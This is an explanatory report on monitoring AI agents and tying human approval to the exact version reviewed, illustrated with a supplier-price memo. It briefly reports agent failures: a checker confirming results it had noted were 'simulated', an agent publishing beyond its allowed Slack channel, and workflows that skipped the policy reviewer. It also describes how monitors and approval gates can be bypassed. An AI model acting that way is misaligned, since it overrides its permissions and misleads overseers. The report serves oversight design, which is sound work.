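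For the memo, a program could do this tracing by correcting each doubtful entry in turn and recalculating the recommendation. Taking the VAT off B's price changes the recommendation to B, so the program should flag that entry. But it would miss A's old price, because updating that to 9.20 while B stays at 11.20 leaves the recommendation at A. To catch it, the program would have to change both entries together or check the price gap between A and B as well as the recommendation. Two doubtful entries give four combinations, as in the table above, but ten would give 1,024, so testing every combination works only for a short list.

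*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise recommends recording critical assumptions rather than every background belief. It proposes linking each assumption to the claims that depend on it, so that those claims are reopened when the facts change. The proposal is not backed by an experiment.

People may also overlook a problem recorded in a long register. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used agents to prove that an operating system works correctly. The agents had recorded a substantial problem in the design document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full because it contained so many irrelevant details. They learned of the problem only when an agent had to decide whether the project was finished.

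**Sources.** The monitor stores a fingerprint of the file when the agent reads it, computes the fingerprint again before the work goes out, and raises an alarm if the two differ. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's content. The same content always gives the same code, and changing even one digit almost certainly gives a different one.

This comparison would not catch the error in the memo, because nobody changed the export between morning and noon. Comparing the source the manager wanted with the one the agent used would catch it. An age limit would also catch it, if the age is measured from the date of the prices rather than from when the agent read them.

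A practitioner's post, *Freshness Guards for Long-Running AI Coding Agents* (2026), explains how to combine such checks. Before planning, a program takes a fingerprint of the project and lists the files the plan depends on. Whatever the agent has read expires after a set time, often 5 to 15 minutes in a busy project. Just before the agent writes anything, the program compares the project with the earlier fingerprint. The agent rereads any ordinary file that has changed, and plans again if a critical file has changed. The post advises against rereading everything at every step, because teams switch off checks that slow them down. It gives no measurements, and its time limits would be too short for a price list that changes four times a year.

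*LedgerAgent* (2026) tests something similar. A program stores the results of the agent's successful queries in a fixed form, separately from the conversation. Before any action that would change a customer's data, another program checks the action against the stored facts. This made agents follow company policy more reliably in customer-service tasks, and the remaining failures were mostly actions the agents never took or details they filled in wrongly. But the supplier agent's reading of the export was also a successful query, so the ledger would have stored 10.00 as a fact unless it also held the date of the price.

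Totals and differences between versions can expose damage from editing. In an IT Brew article on the DELEGATE-52 study, Shanti Greene, head of data science at a software company, recommends saving a plain-text file after each stage and counting the words in documents that shouldn't change. A word count reveals a missing paragraph but not a change from 9.20 to 10.00, and the best models in that study altered more content than they dropped. For a ledger, the sum of all amounts is a better check, although it doesn't reveal an entry in the wrong category.

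**Claims.** *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes between statements that an agent derived from a source and statements that the source supports. The agent derived "11.20 net" from B's quote, but the quote doesn't support the word "net", and a program that looks only for the number will miss the error. Someone has to judge the whole claim, and the link from the claim to the quote must include the line about tax, wherever it appears in the quote.

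A link can't replace the source log, because even a claim with a supporting passage can rest on the wrong source, as A's price does. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, no current test of research agents follows the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

**Status and actions.** *EAIR* (2026), a study of several agents working together, found that in 62.1% of runs of one business workflow, the work bypassed the only reviewer that had the company's policy. A record of who had reviewed the work reached the approval step in only 3.8% of runs. A monitor that checked only the final decisions would miss both problems, but a log of status changes would show that the "reviewed" step was missing.

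The hard part is deciding which actions count as outgoing. If the firm's list contains "send email" and "publish" but not "save in the committee's folder", the monitor will miss the memo. A list of suspicious words is no substitute, since a simple keyword search in *Locating Hidden Failures* missed 77% of the unsafe actions that a full reading found. An approval is also useful only if it names the right version of the memo, and the log can't show whether the approver had read it.

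### Can a model find the mistake in a log?

A monitor can use fixed checks for fingerprints, age limits, totals and version differences. These checks give the same result for the same input and need no understanding of the work. Deciding whether a quote supports the word "net" takes judgement, and a firm with thousands of runs will want a model to do that.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs and finds that in 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. In one case, a checking agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" and then confirmed the result anyway. The study estimates that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures, and that records of where facts came from could have addressed 38%. A language model made these estimates,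 and nobody reran the agents with either control in place.

Tests of actual judges are less encouraging. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, six leading models read long logs and had to name the step of the first mistake. The best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the software runs, which might be close enough for a person who then reads the surrounding steps. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best method tested named the failing step in 45% of 126 failed runs, compared with 12% for random choice.

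Deciding only whether a run failed is easier, but judges err in opposite directions. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, and about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%, and the share of its alarms that were false was only slightly lower.

Newer models still often report mistakes in successful runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave judges 47 failed coding runs and 10 successful ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, while a human annotator who didn't know the outcomes reported a mistake in one. A successful run can contain a real mistake, as the memo does, but the annotator's result suggests that most of the models' reports were wrong.

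Shen and colleagues also measured where the failed runs had gone wrong by restarting the agent many times from different points in each run and counting how often it succeeded. The chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps that judges named, and judges named the step where it fell most in only 7 of 188 answers. They may still have been right about the other steps. If an agent nearly always misreads VAT, its chance of success is already low before it opens the quote, so the misreading itself causes almost no further fall.

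Judges do much better when they have a definite claim to check and must show their evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called Sauron that works this way. It receives a list of requirements, such as "the saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data". One model searches the log and the final files and proposes claims, citing the exact location of the evidence for each. A program compares exact values, and a separate model judges the rest, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict only if checked claims support it, and it keeps a record of the evidence.

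The researchers planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm in 2% of the clean runs. Of two other checkers with access to the entire log, one caught 84% with false alarms in 13% of clean runs, and the other caught 74% with false alarms in 7%. Access to the log helped Sauron considerably. Its score on a mixed set of requirements fell from 0.96 to 0.81 out of 1 when the researchers gave it only the final files.

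Sauron had more trouble finding real errors than planted ones. On 148 logs in which people had marked the agents' errors, it located 73% of them in research questions and 43% in software tasks. It both located the error and named its kind correctly in 44% and 10% of cases, respectively. Its good results on planted faults also depended on a list of requirements. If nobody writes "compare prices without VAT" on the list, nothing directs Sauron to check for the tax. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, the planted-fault runs came from the company's own collection, and a single model produced all of those runs.

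Smaller tests of claim checking fall in between. In *DeepFact* (2026), the best checker judged 83.4% of claims from research reports correctly, compared with 69.1% for the best general research agent and 58.5% for the best older method. The automatic check in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares each agent's sentences with what that agent received to find where in a chain of handoffs a claim lost its support. It agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. In one of the systems examined, 85% of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it.

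Training can also make general models better at reading logs. *Locating Hidden Failures* trained a small model on its labelled runs and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On one set of computer tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. To do the same, an office would need its own labelled failures, which few offices keep.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 5% of runs contain a harmful source change, and the monitor catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs. Of 1,000 runs, 50 contain a harmful change, and the monitor catches 40. It also flags 95 of the 950 others. The share of real alarms is

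40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate and with how common harmful changes are. In every case, the monitor catches 80% of the harmful changes.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 runs if 5% are harmful | Share real | Alarms per 1,000 runs if 1% are harmful | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 30% | 107 | 7% |
| 5% | 88 | 46% | 58 | 14% |
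| 2% | 59 | 68% | 28 | 29% |
| 1% | 50 | 81% | 18 | 45% |

Catching every harmful change would help much less than avoiding false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, catching every harmful change would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 30% to 34%. Alarms also become less reliable as agents improve, because fewer runs contain a harmful change.

Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades under the name "base-rate fallacy". *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts related to a true attack. According to figures in *Veritas-RPM* (2026), 74% to 99% of alarms from hospital patient monitors required no action, and staff respond more slowly to real events when most alarms are false.

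The example rates of 80% and 10% are close to what a real monitor has achieved. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests warnings that appear while an agent is still working. In its best case, on customer-service tasks, the monitor caught 83.7% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.8% of good runs. But 25 of the 48 versions tested never raised an alarm. About half of GPT-5.5's software runs had failed, which makes its figures look better than they are. They imply false alarms in roughly 55% of the good runs, so if only 5% of runs failed, about 7% of its alarms would be real.

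Checks of references show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs and models on 2,526 bibliography entries, many of them invented or altered. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the bad entries but also flagged 41% of the good ones. At those rates, if 2% of a report's references were bad, someone who looked up every flagged reference would check about 24 correct ones for each bad one.

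Kim and colleagues also found a way to reduce false alarms. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could look up entries with a rule-based program, it caught 99% of the bad ones but flagged 43% of the good ones, because models tended to reject an entry as soon as one search found nothing. When the program decided the clear cases first and passed only the doubtful ones to Sonnet, the two together still caught 99% of the bad entries and flagged under 4% of the good ones. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test. Still, it makes sense in other work too to run fixed checks first and use a model only for the cases they leave open.

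An alarm can be worth having even if only 30% of the memos it flags contain a harmful change. If each memo takes ten minutes to check, the 135 flagged memos take 1,350 minutes, or about 34 per harmful change found. Checking all 1,000 memos would take 200 minutes per harmful change, even if the reader missed none. Of the 865 memos without an alarm, only 10, or about 1.2%, would contain a harmful change. The manager needs to know these figures because someone who expects every alarm to be right may stop checking flagged memos after a few false alarms.

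### Cost and privacy

Computing a fingerprint costs almost nothing. Sauron's check of 100 assistant tasks, which had 26 requirements each on average, cost $298, or about $3 per task. It cost nearly twice as much per log on the logs with real errors, because ruling out an error can require reading everything. The report page for Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. It recommends the strongest monitoring where the stakes are high, the agent can't undo its actions, or the agent has wide freedom in choosing tools. By that standard, the firm could use only fixed checks while the memo is being drafted, then pay for a model to check the claims once before the memo goes to the committee. The recommendation comes from a group of researchers and companies, and the page reports no test of it.

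A more complete log can expose more private information. If it contains every passage the agent read, it is a second copy of the firm's quotes, emails and personnel files, often open to people who couldn't open the originals. Recording only the location of each passage avoids the copy, but the evidence is lost if somebody changes the source. A fingerprint of a whole file shows whether the file has changed without storing its content, but a fingerprint of a single price doesn't keep the price secret, since anyone who suspects that it lies between 5.00 and 15.00 can compute the fingerprints of all 1,001 possibilities and find the match. The log of approvals also records how employees work, for example that the manager approved a six-page memo eleven seconds after opening it. This helps identify careless reviews, but staff may reasonably want to know who can see it.

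### What if the agent never noticed its assumption?

The most serious objection to these records, which also applies to lists of assumptions, is that an agent can't write down what it never noticed. *Solver Agent* acknowledges that its register reduces the risk of a tacit choice but doesn't remove it. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, agents caught their own first mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven, so a register that the agent fills in from memory will have many gaps.

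The objection applies mainly to the register. The program around the agent carries out every query and every save, so it can write the source log and the action log itself without relying on the agent's account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a content filter stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The published labels attributed 21 of these failures to some other agent. A record of which program or agent produced each text would have made the cause obvious.

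A second reader may help expose unchecked assumptions. The researchers in the operating-system project found it infeasible to review everything their agents assumed. They regularly had an agent write down the state of the work and gave those notes to a fresh agent, which often exposed an assumption that had blocked progress. They report this as experience, without a comparison. A fresh reader can also miss what the original agent missed, as BOBA's model reviewers did when they accepted most of the faulty code that had passed its author's tests.

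*Accountable partial understanding* suggests that an auditor test the records by changing a setting, a permission or a document and checking whether the system reopens the claims that depend on it. For the supplier memo, the firm could change A's price in a copy of the database and see whether an alarm follows. This would reveal a missing entry for a price or date that the firm thought to test, but not for an assumption that nobody at the firm had noticed.

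Fixed fields are probably the simplest remedy for common assumptions. If every price in the agent's notes must have a currency, a date and an entry for tax ("included", "excluded" or "not stated"), the agent has to look for the VAT line or leave a visible gap. A program can then flag every "not stated" without understanding the memo. The agent could still write "excluded" on the assumption that firms usually quote net prices, so the field should also require the source passage that supports the entry.

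## How can approval be tied to the version that was reviewed?

Suppose a monitor flags both errors in the supplier memo, the agent corrects them, and the manager replies "looks good". Before the memo reaches the committee, somebody may edit it or A's price may change. The manager didn't say which version she was approving or for what use, so nobody can tell whether her approval still applies. A firm can avoid this with a fixed sequence of states for the memo, a record of what the manager approved, and a program that compares the memo with that record before anything goes out.

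### The release rule

The memo is always in one of four states: draft, under review, approved or released.

| Change of state | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Draft to under review | The agent | It submits a fixed version with its sources and assumptions |
| Under review to draft | The manager | She wants changes |
| Under review to approved | The manager | She accepts this version for a named use |
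| Approved to released | A release program | The memo and its sources still match the approval, which has not expired |
| Approved to under review | The release program | The memo or a source has changed, or the approval has expired |

*Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for packages of several files. Any change after the package is "frozen" sends it back to the start and cancels approvals of the old version. The proposal draws on three of Liu's own systems, and nobody has yet tested whether it catches more errors than existing checks.

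The agent that prepares the memo should not have permission to save anything in the committee's folder. An instruction not to release the memo works only if the agent remembers it and interprets it correctly, and the agent that published its NanoGPT method had been told to post only to Slack. If the supplier agent lacks permission and wrongly assumes it may release the memo, it gets an error message and the memo stays a draft.

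The agent must not be able to write the approval record either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Approved Actions* that if an agent describes both what somebody approved and what it then did, the check relies entirely on the agent's own account. Their system, EffectMatch, also does not start an operation if the agent could make any lasting change that the system can neither observe nor block. For the memo, the firm would have to cut off the agent's access to channels such as the manager's email account, from which it could send the memo directly to the committee.

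### What the approval record contains

| Field | Entry for the memo |
|---|---|
| Document | Supplier memo, version 2, fingerprint 4b9d |
| Sources | Price database, read Tuesday 10:05, A at 9.20 net; B's quote, fingerprint e03a, 11.20 including 20% VAT |
| Assumptions accepted | Delivery costs the same from A and B |
| Approver | The manager |
| Permitted use | Agenda of Thursday's purchasing committee |
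| Expiry | Thursday, 17:00 |

The document's fingerprint identifies the text that the manager read, and the sources show which facts she relied on. The committee can see from the accepted assumption what she knowingly left unchecked. If delivery from A turns out to cost more, a reader can see that the comparison depends on this assumption.

The permitted use prevents anyone from relying on the memo in a contract negotiation next month. The expiry date covers changes that no program checks for, such as a new supplier entering the market.

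### The memo from draft to release

The agent submits version 1 with a note that A's price comes from last quarter's export and that B's tax status is unclear. The manager returns it. The agent queries the database again, finds the VAT line in B's quote and submits version 2, in which A costs 9.20 and B costs 9.33. The agent adds that the gap is small enough for delivery times to decide between them. On Tuesday the manager approves version 2.

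On Wednesday a colleague asks the agent to cut the memo to one page, and it deletes the sentence about delivery times. All the figures are still correct, but the committee would now read a gap of 1.4% as a clear win for A. The release program computes the new version's fingerprint and, because it differs from 4b9d, returns the memo to review. The program can show the manager the deleted sentence, so she doesn't need to reread everything. She asks the agent to put it back and cut something else, then approves version 3.

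That afternoon supplier A raises its price from 9.20 to 9.40, which makes supplier B cheaper by 0.07. Nobody has changed the memo, so its fingerprint still matches the record. But before releasing the memo on Thursday, the program queries the database again, finds the new price and sends the memo back to review. If the record had held only the memo's fingerprint, the program would have released it with a recommendation for the wrong supplier.

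The rule can't undo a release. If A's price changes after the committee has received the memo, the firm has to send a correction, but the permitted use at least shows who needs it.

### Which changes should reopen an approval?

Some sources change constantly, and a memo sent back for review after every change might never reach the committee. The firm therefore needs a threshold for material changes, meaning those that could affect the decision.

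A general threshold such as 5% would be too loose here, because B becomes cheaper once A's price rises by just 1.4%. The release program can instead recalculate the comparison and reopen the approval if the recommendation changes or the gap moves by more than a set amount. This calculation is reliable only if the other figures are correct, so the manager should set the threshold when she approves the memo, after checking both prices.

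Suppose she allows A's price to move by 0.05. The program has to measure each change from the price she approved, not from its own last reading. Otherwise, A's price could rise by 0.02 a day for seven days, from 9.20 to 9.34, and pass B's without any measured change reaching the threshold. The program can report moves below the threshold in a covering note to the committee, leaving the approved text unchanged.

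A numeric threshold doesn't work for changes in wording. A new clause in B's quote could be trivial or could add a delivery charge, so any change to the quote should reopen the approval.

A stricter rule suits actions such as payments. In EffectMatch, an approval covers one execution, and any change in the task's state cancels the approval. If someone approves paying an invoice and the firm then blocklists the vendor, the payment needs a new approval even though the invoice hasn't changed.

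### What an approval doesn't cover

Agents often ask for permission one operation at a time. The manager might let the supplier agent open B's quote, read the export and save a file, all of which are harmless. But allowing these operations doesn't mean she has agreed that the committee may rely on a comparison between a gross price and an old one.

Liu describes a research package in which every file passed its own check. The ledger in the package supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate, but the report gave a score of 100 and a top rating, "Gold Path". Liu proposes having a separate program recalculate the result from the ledger and compare it with every file that states it. For the memo, this program would recalculate the price gap and compare it with both the memo and the agenda line. It would find "B costs 12% more than A" still on the agenda even if somebody had corrected the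 memo.

An approved operation can also do more than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an application that approves changing an invoice from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, which is a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, also creates a notification. The database reports success even though nobody approved the notification.

Approving a text is also different from approving its publication. In the essay *Approval Gates for AI Agents*, Shev, a practitioner, imagines an agent that prepares ten social media posts, receives the reply "looks good" and publishes all ten at once. The user may have meant only that the wording was fine. Shev recommends that approval name the action, for example "publish this now", whenever it is public, costs money or is hard to undo. Approval for a batch should also specify the number of items and when they may go out.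 Shev doesn't test this advice, but it would remove the ambiguity in the manager's "looks good".

### Where to place checkpoints

A checkpoint just before release protects the committee, but by then the agent may have built many steps on an early mistake. Earlier checkpoints reduce this wasted work but take more of the reviewer's time.

Suppose each step has a chance p of a mistake, and every step from the first mistake onwards has to be redone. The chance that a mistake has occurred by step k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Adding this up over n steps gives the average number of spoiled steps:

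n − (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p.

If a task has twenty steps, a 5% chance of a mistake at each, and a check only at the end, an average of about 7.8 steps are spoiled. With a perfect check and repair after every five steps, the average is about 0.70 spoiled steps per block, or 2.8 in total. The table adds the time for the checks, measured in steps.

| Check after every | Number of checks | Spoiled steps | Rework plus checks, if a check takes as long as one step | The same, if a check takes as long as three steps |
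|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| 10 steps | 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| 2 steps | 10 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 31.5 |
| 1 step | 20 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 61.0 |

Two to four checks work best if checking is quick. If a check takes as long as three steps, a second one saves almost nothing, and checking every step is far worse than checking only at the end.

Real checks miss some mistakes, while the model's checks catch them all. If each check catches only half the mistakes, checking every five steps leaves about 4.7 spoiled steps, roughly as many as a perfect check every ten. The model also treats all steps as equally risky and all mistakes as equally harmful, and it leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a reviewer. But agents in the BOBA chains made more new mistakes after an unrepaired one, which makes early checks more valuable than they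 are in the model.

The model's most important assumption is that the agent can redo every step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an irreversible action permanently reduces the outcomes an agent can reach. A checkpoint therefore belongs immediately before such an action, even if the previous checkpoint was only one step earlier.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller model that counts the time people need to confirm a result, find the first mistake and correct it, as well as the time the agent needs to redo its work. It also allows error rates to differ between steps. In a five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after the second, third and fifth steps, so the checks are closest together where mistakes are most likely.

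They then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints placed by the model, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with only a final check. The extra checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with late mistakes took 4.5% longer. For the memo, this favours a check right after the agent has collected the prices.

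The comparison covers only runs that contained a mistake. In a run without one, extra checkpoints would mostly add time, so the average saving would be smaller for a reliable agent. The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they see it. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants failed to identify the mistake in 5 of 40 runs.

### Do checks before consequential actions help?

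The memo needs a check before its release because that step affects other people. Experiments with customer-service agents suggest that it makes sense to concentrate checks on steps like this. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only gather information. In airline tasks, each extra or missing changing action, compared with the number in a correct run, lowered the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 87% to 96%, depending on the model. Each extra or missing information step lowered them by 4% to 19%.

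The scoring explains part of this difference, because the test judges success largely by the final state of a database, which read-only actions can't alter. The analysis also counts actions without looking at what led to them, so the count can be right even when an agent misreads a fare and then books the wrong ticket. The result is a good reason to check before an agent makes changes, but it doesn't show that reading errors are harmless.

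Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard, SABER, uses a second model that detects actions that would change something, describes them in plain language and prompts the user to confirm them. SABER also repeats the relevant rules to the agent and removes old material from its context. Actions that change something make up 14% to 18% of all steps, so a twenty-step task would have about three confirmations. The table shows success rates on two sets of tasks whose errors the researchers had corrected.

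| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

Asking the user accounted for only part of the improvement. With Qwen3-Thinking on the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each raised success by about 10 percentage points on their own, and by about 20 together. On the retail tasks, each raised success by about 14 points on its own, but using both raised it by only 11.

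The users were also simulated, by a language model that had a clear goal and read every confirmation request. Real users may approve requests without reading them, so SABER's results show what confirmation can achieve with an attentive user.

An agent can also check its own action before it asks anyone. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agent should look for evidence against the action, because a wrong action can pass every check that looks for support. For example, a supplier agent that checks whether B's quote contains the figure 11.20 will find that it does. If it instead asks what would show that 11.20 is not a net price, it has a reason to look for a line about VAT.

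The BLACKSWAN method has the agent predict what an action will achieve, list specific ways it could be wrong, and only then look for evidence. The agent can't drop a suspicion from the list once it has started looking. On 417 difficult tasks with simulated apps, a Qwen model completed 58% without checks and 85% with BLACKSWAN. It completed 64% with the BLACKSWAN researchers' version of a rival method that looks for supporting evidence. The rival method's developers had reported 70%.

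The order of these steps mattered. In a separate comparison, the model completed 82% of tasks when it listed possible faults in advance, 76% with a list of conditions to confirm, and 73% when it looked for faults without a list.

On three of the four models tested, BLACKSWAN cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as running the agent without checks. It works only when the agent proposes an action, so it is least suited to catching a required action that the agent never proposes. Such omissions were the most common error for every method, although BLACKSWAN reduced them too.

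*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests having a separate model check proposed actions before agents change records or give up on a customer. The share of telecom tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents, by an average of 17 percentage points. For airline tasks, the share rose for four agents and fell for two. After at most two rejections, the program carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. This keeps a faulty check from blocking a customer-service agent forever, but a release program should leave the memo unreleased when it reaches the rejection limit.

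In *Look Before You Leap*, a simple fixed check by Althoubi (2026) caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they ran, and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Althoubi also tested edits that identify their place in a file by line number. If the file had shifted by a single line, these edits corrupted it 99.1% of the time. Someone who approves "replace line 12" has therefore approved it only for the version in which line 12 contains the text they expect.

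### Holding a change back until the check is done

Checking an action in advance can miss its side effects. According to *Cordon* (2026), a survey and proposal on safeguards for agents, early safeguards can stop an action before it does damage, while later ones can detect more of what the agent did but may be too late to prevent it.

Staged execution avoids part of this trade-off by making a change where nobody else can see it yet. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a whole task. The changes become final only if the task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system undoes them or compensates for them.

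EffectMatch makes a database change in a private transaction, records everything that changed, including changes made by triggers, and compares this with the approved result. In the invoice example, it finds the extra notification and undoes both changes. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect one, but the researchers tested only kinds of faults they had anticipated. The system also needs an exact description of the approved result, which is easier to write for an invoice than for a memo.

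A firm can still stage the memo by having a release program prepare the agenda in a folder that only the program can open, check that the memo and the agenda line agree, and then make both visible at once. The program should release a copy of the approved version, because the file at the original address may change again between the check and the release.

Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, take effect outside the firm's systems and can't be held back. Sometimes no confirmation returns, and if the agent retries a payment, it may pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends that the program running the agent check whether the original action succeeded and repeat it only if it did not.

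### Fatigue, delay and approvers who cannot judge the work

People can pay less attention to each approval when they have to give more of them. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all permission requests, and the release rule would add to the problem if the manager had to reapprove a memo after every changed comma. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. It recommends automatic checks alone for low-risk changes, automatic checks plus a colleague's review for medium-risk ones, and approval by several people for high-risk ones.

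AWS's guidance concerns changes to agents, but the same approach can work for documents if the firm carefully defines which edits are low risk. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk, since changing 9.20 to 9.40 alters only one digit. The firm could compute the fingerprint from the memo's plain text, so that any change in wording or figures reopens the approval but a new font doesn't. If the approval reopens, the manager would see only the lines that changed.

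The rule also causes delay, especially if the approver is away. AWS recommends letting low-risk changes go ahead automatically after a time limit and passing higher-risk ones to a backup approver. For the memo, a deputy with the authority to approve it is better than automatic approval, which would again leave the committee relying on a review that never took place. If nobody is available, the firm can still give the committee the memo for discussion, provided that the firm says it is a draft and the committee doesn't base a decision on it.

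The hardest case is an approver who cannot judge the work. A manager who knows nothing about VAT can read the assumption that B's price is net, accept it and sign, and the record will show a complete approval of a wrong memo. More checkpoints would not help her, but the firm could split the review so that someone in accounts confirms the tax treatment and the manager decides whether the memo is suitable for the committee. The approval record should then list who checked what.

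Approvers also need criteria. AWS notes that without them, different approvers reach inconsistent decisions. "Is this memo all right?" is hard to answer. Asking "Does each price have a current source and a stated tax treatment?" would help the manager find the two mistakes in the original memo. If nobody at the firm can answer such a question, the firm shouldn't present the memo as approved, however many people have signed it.
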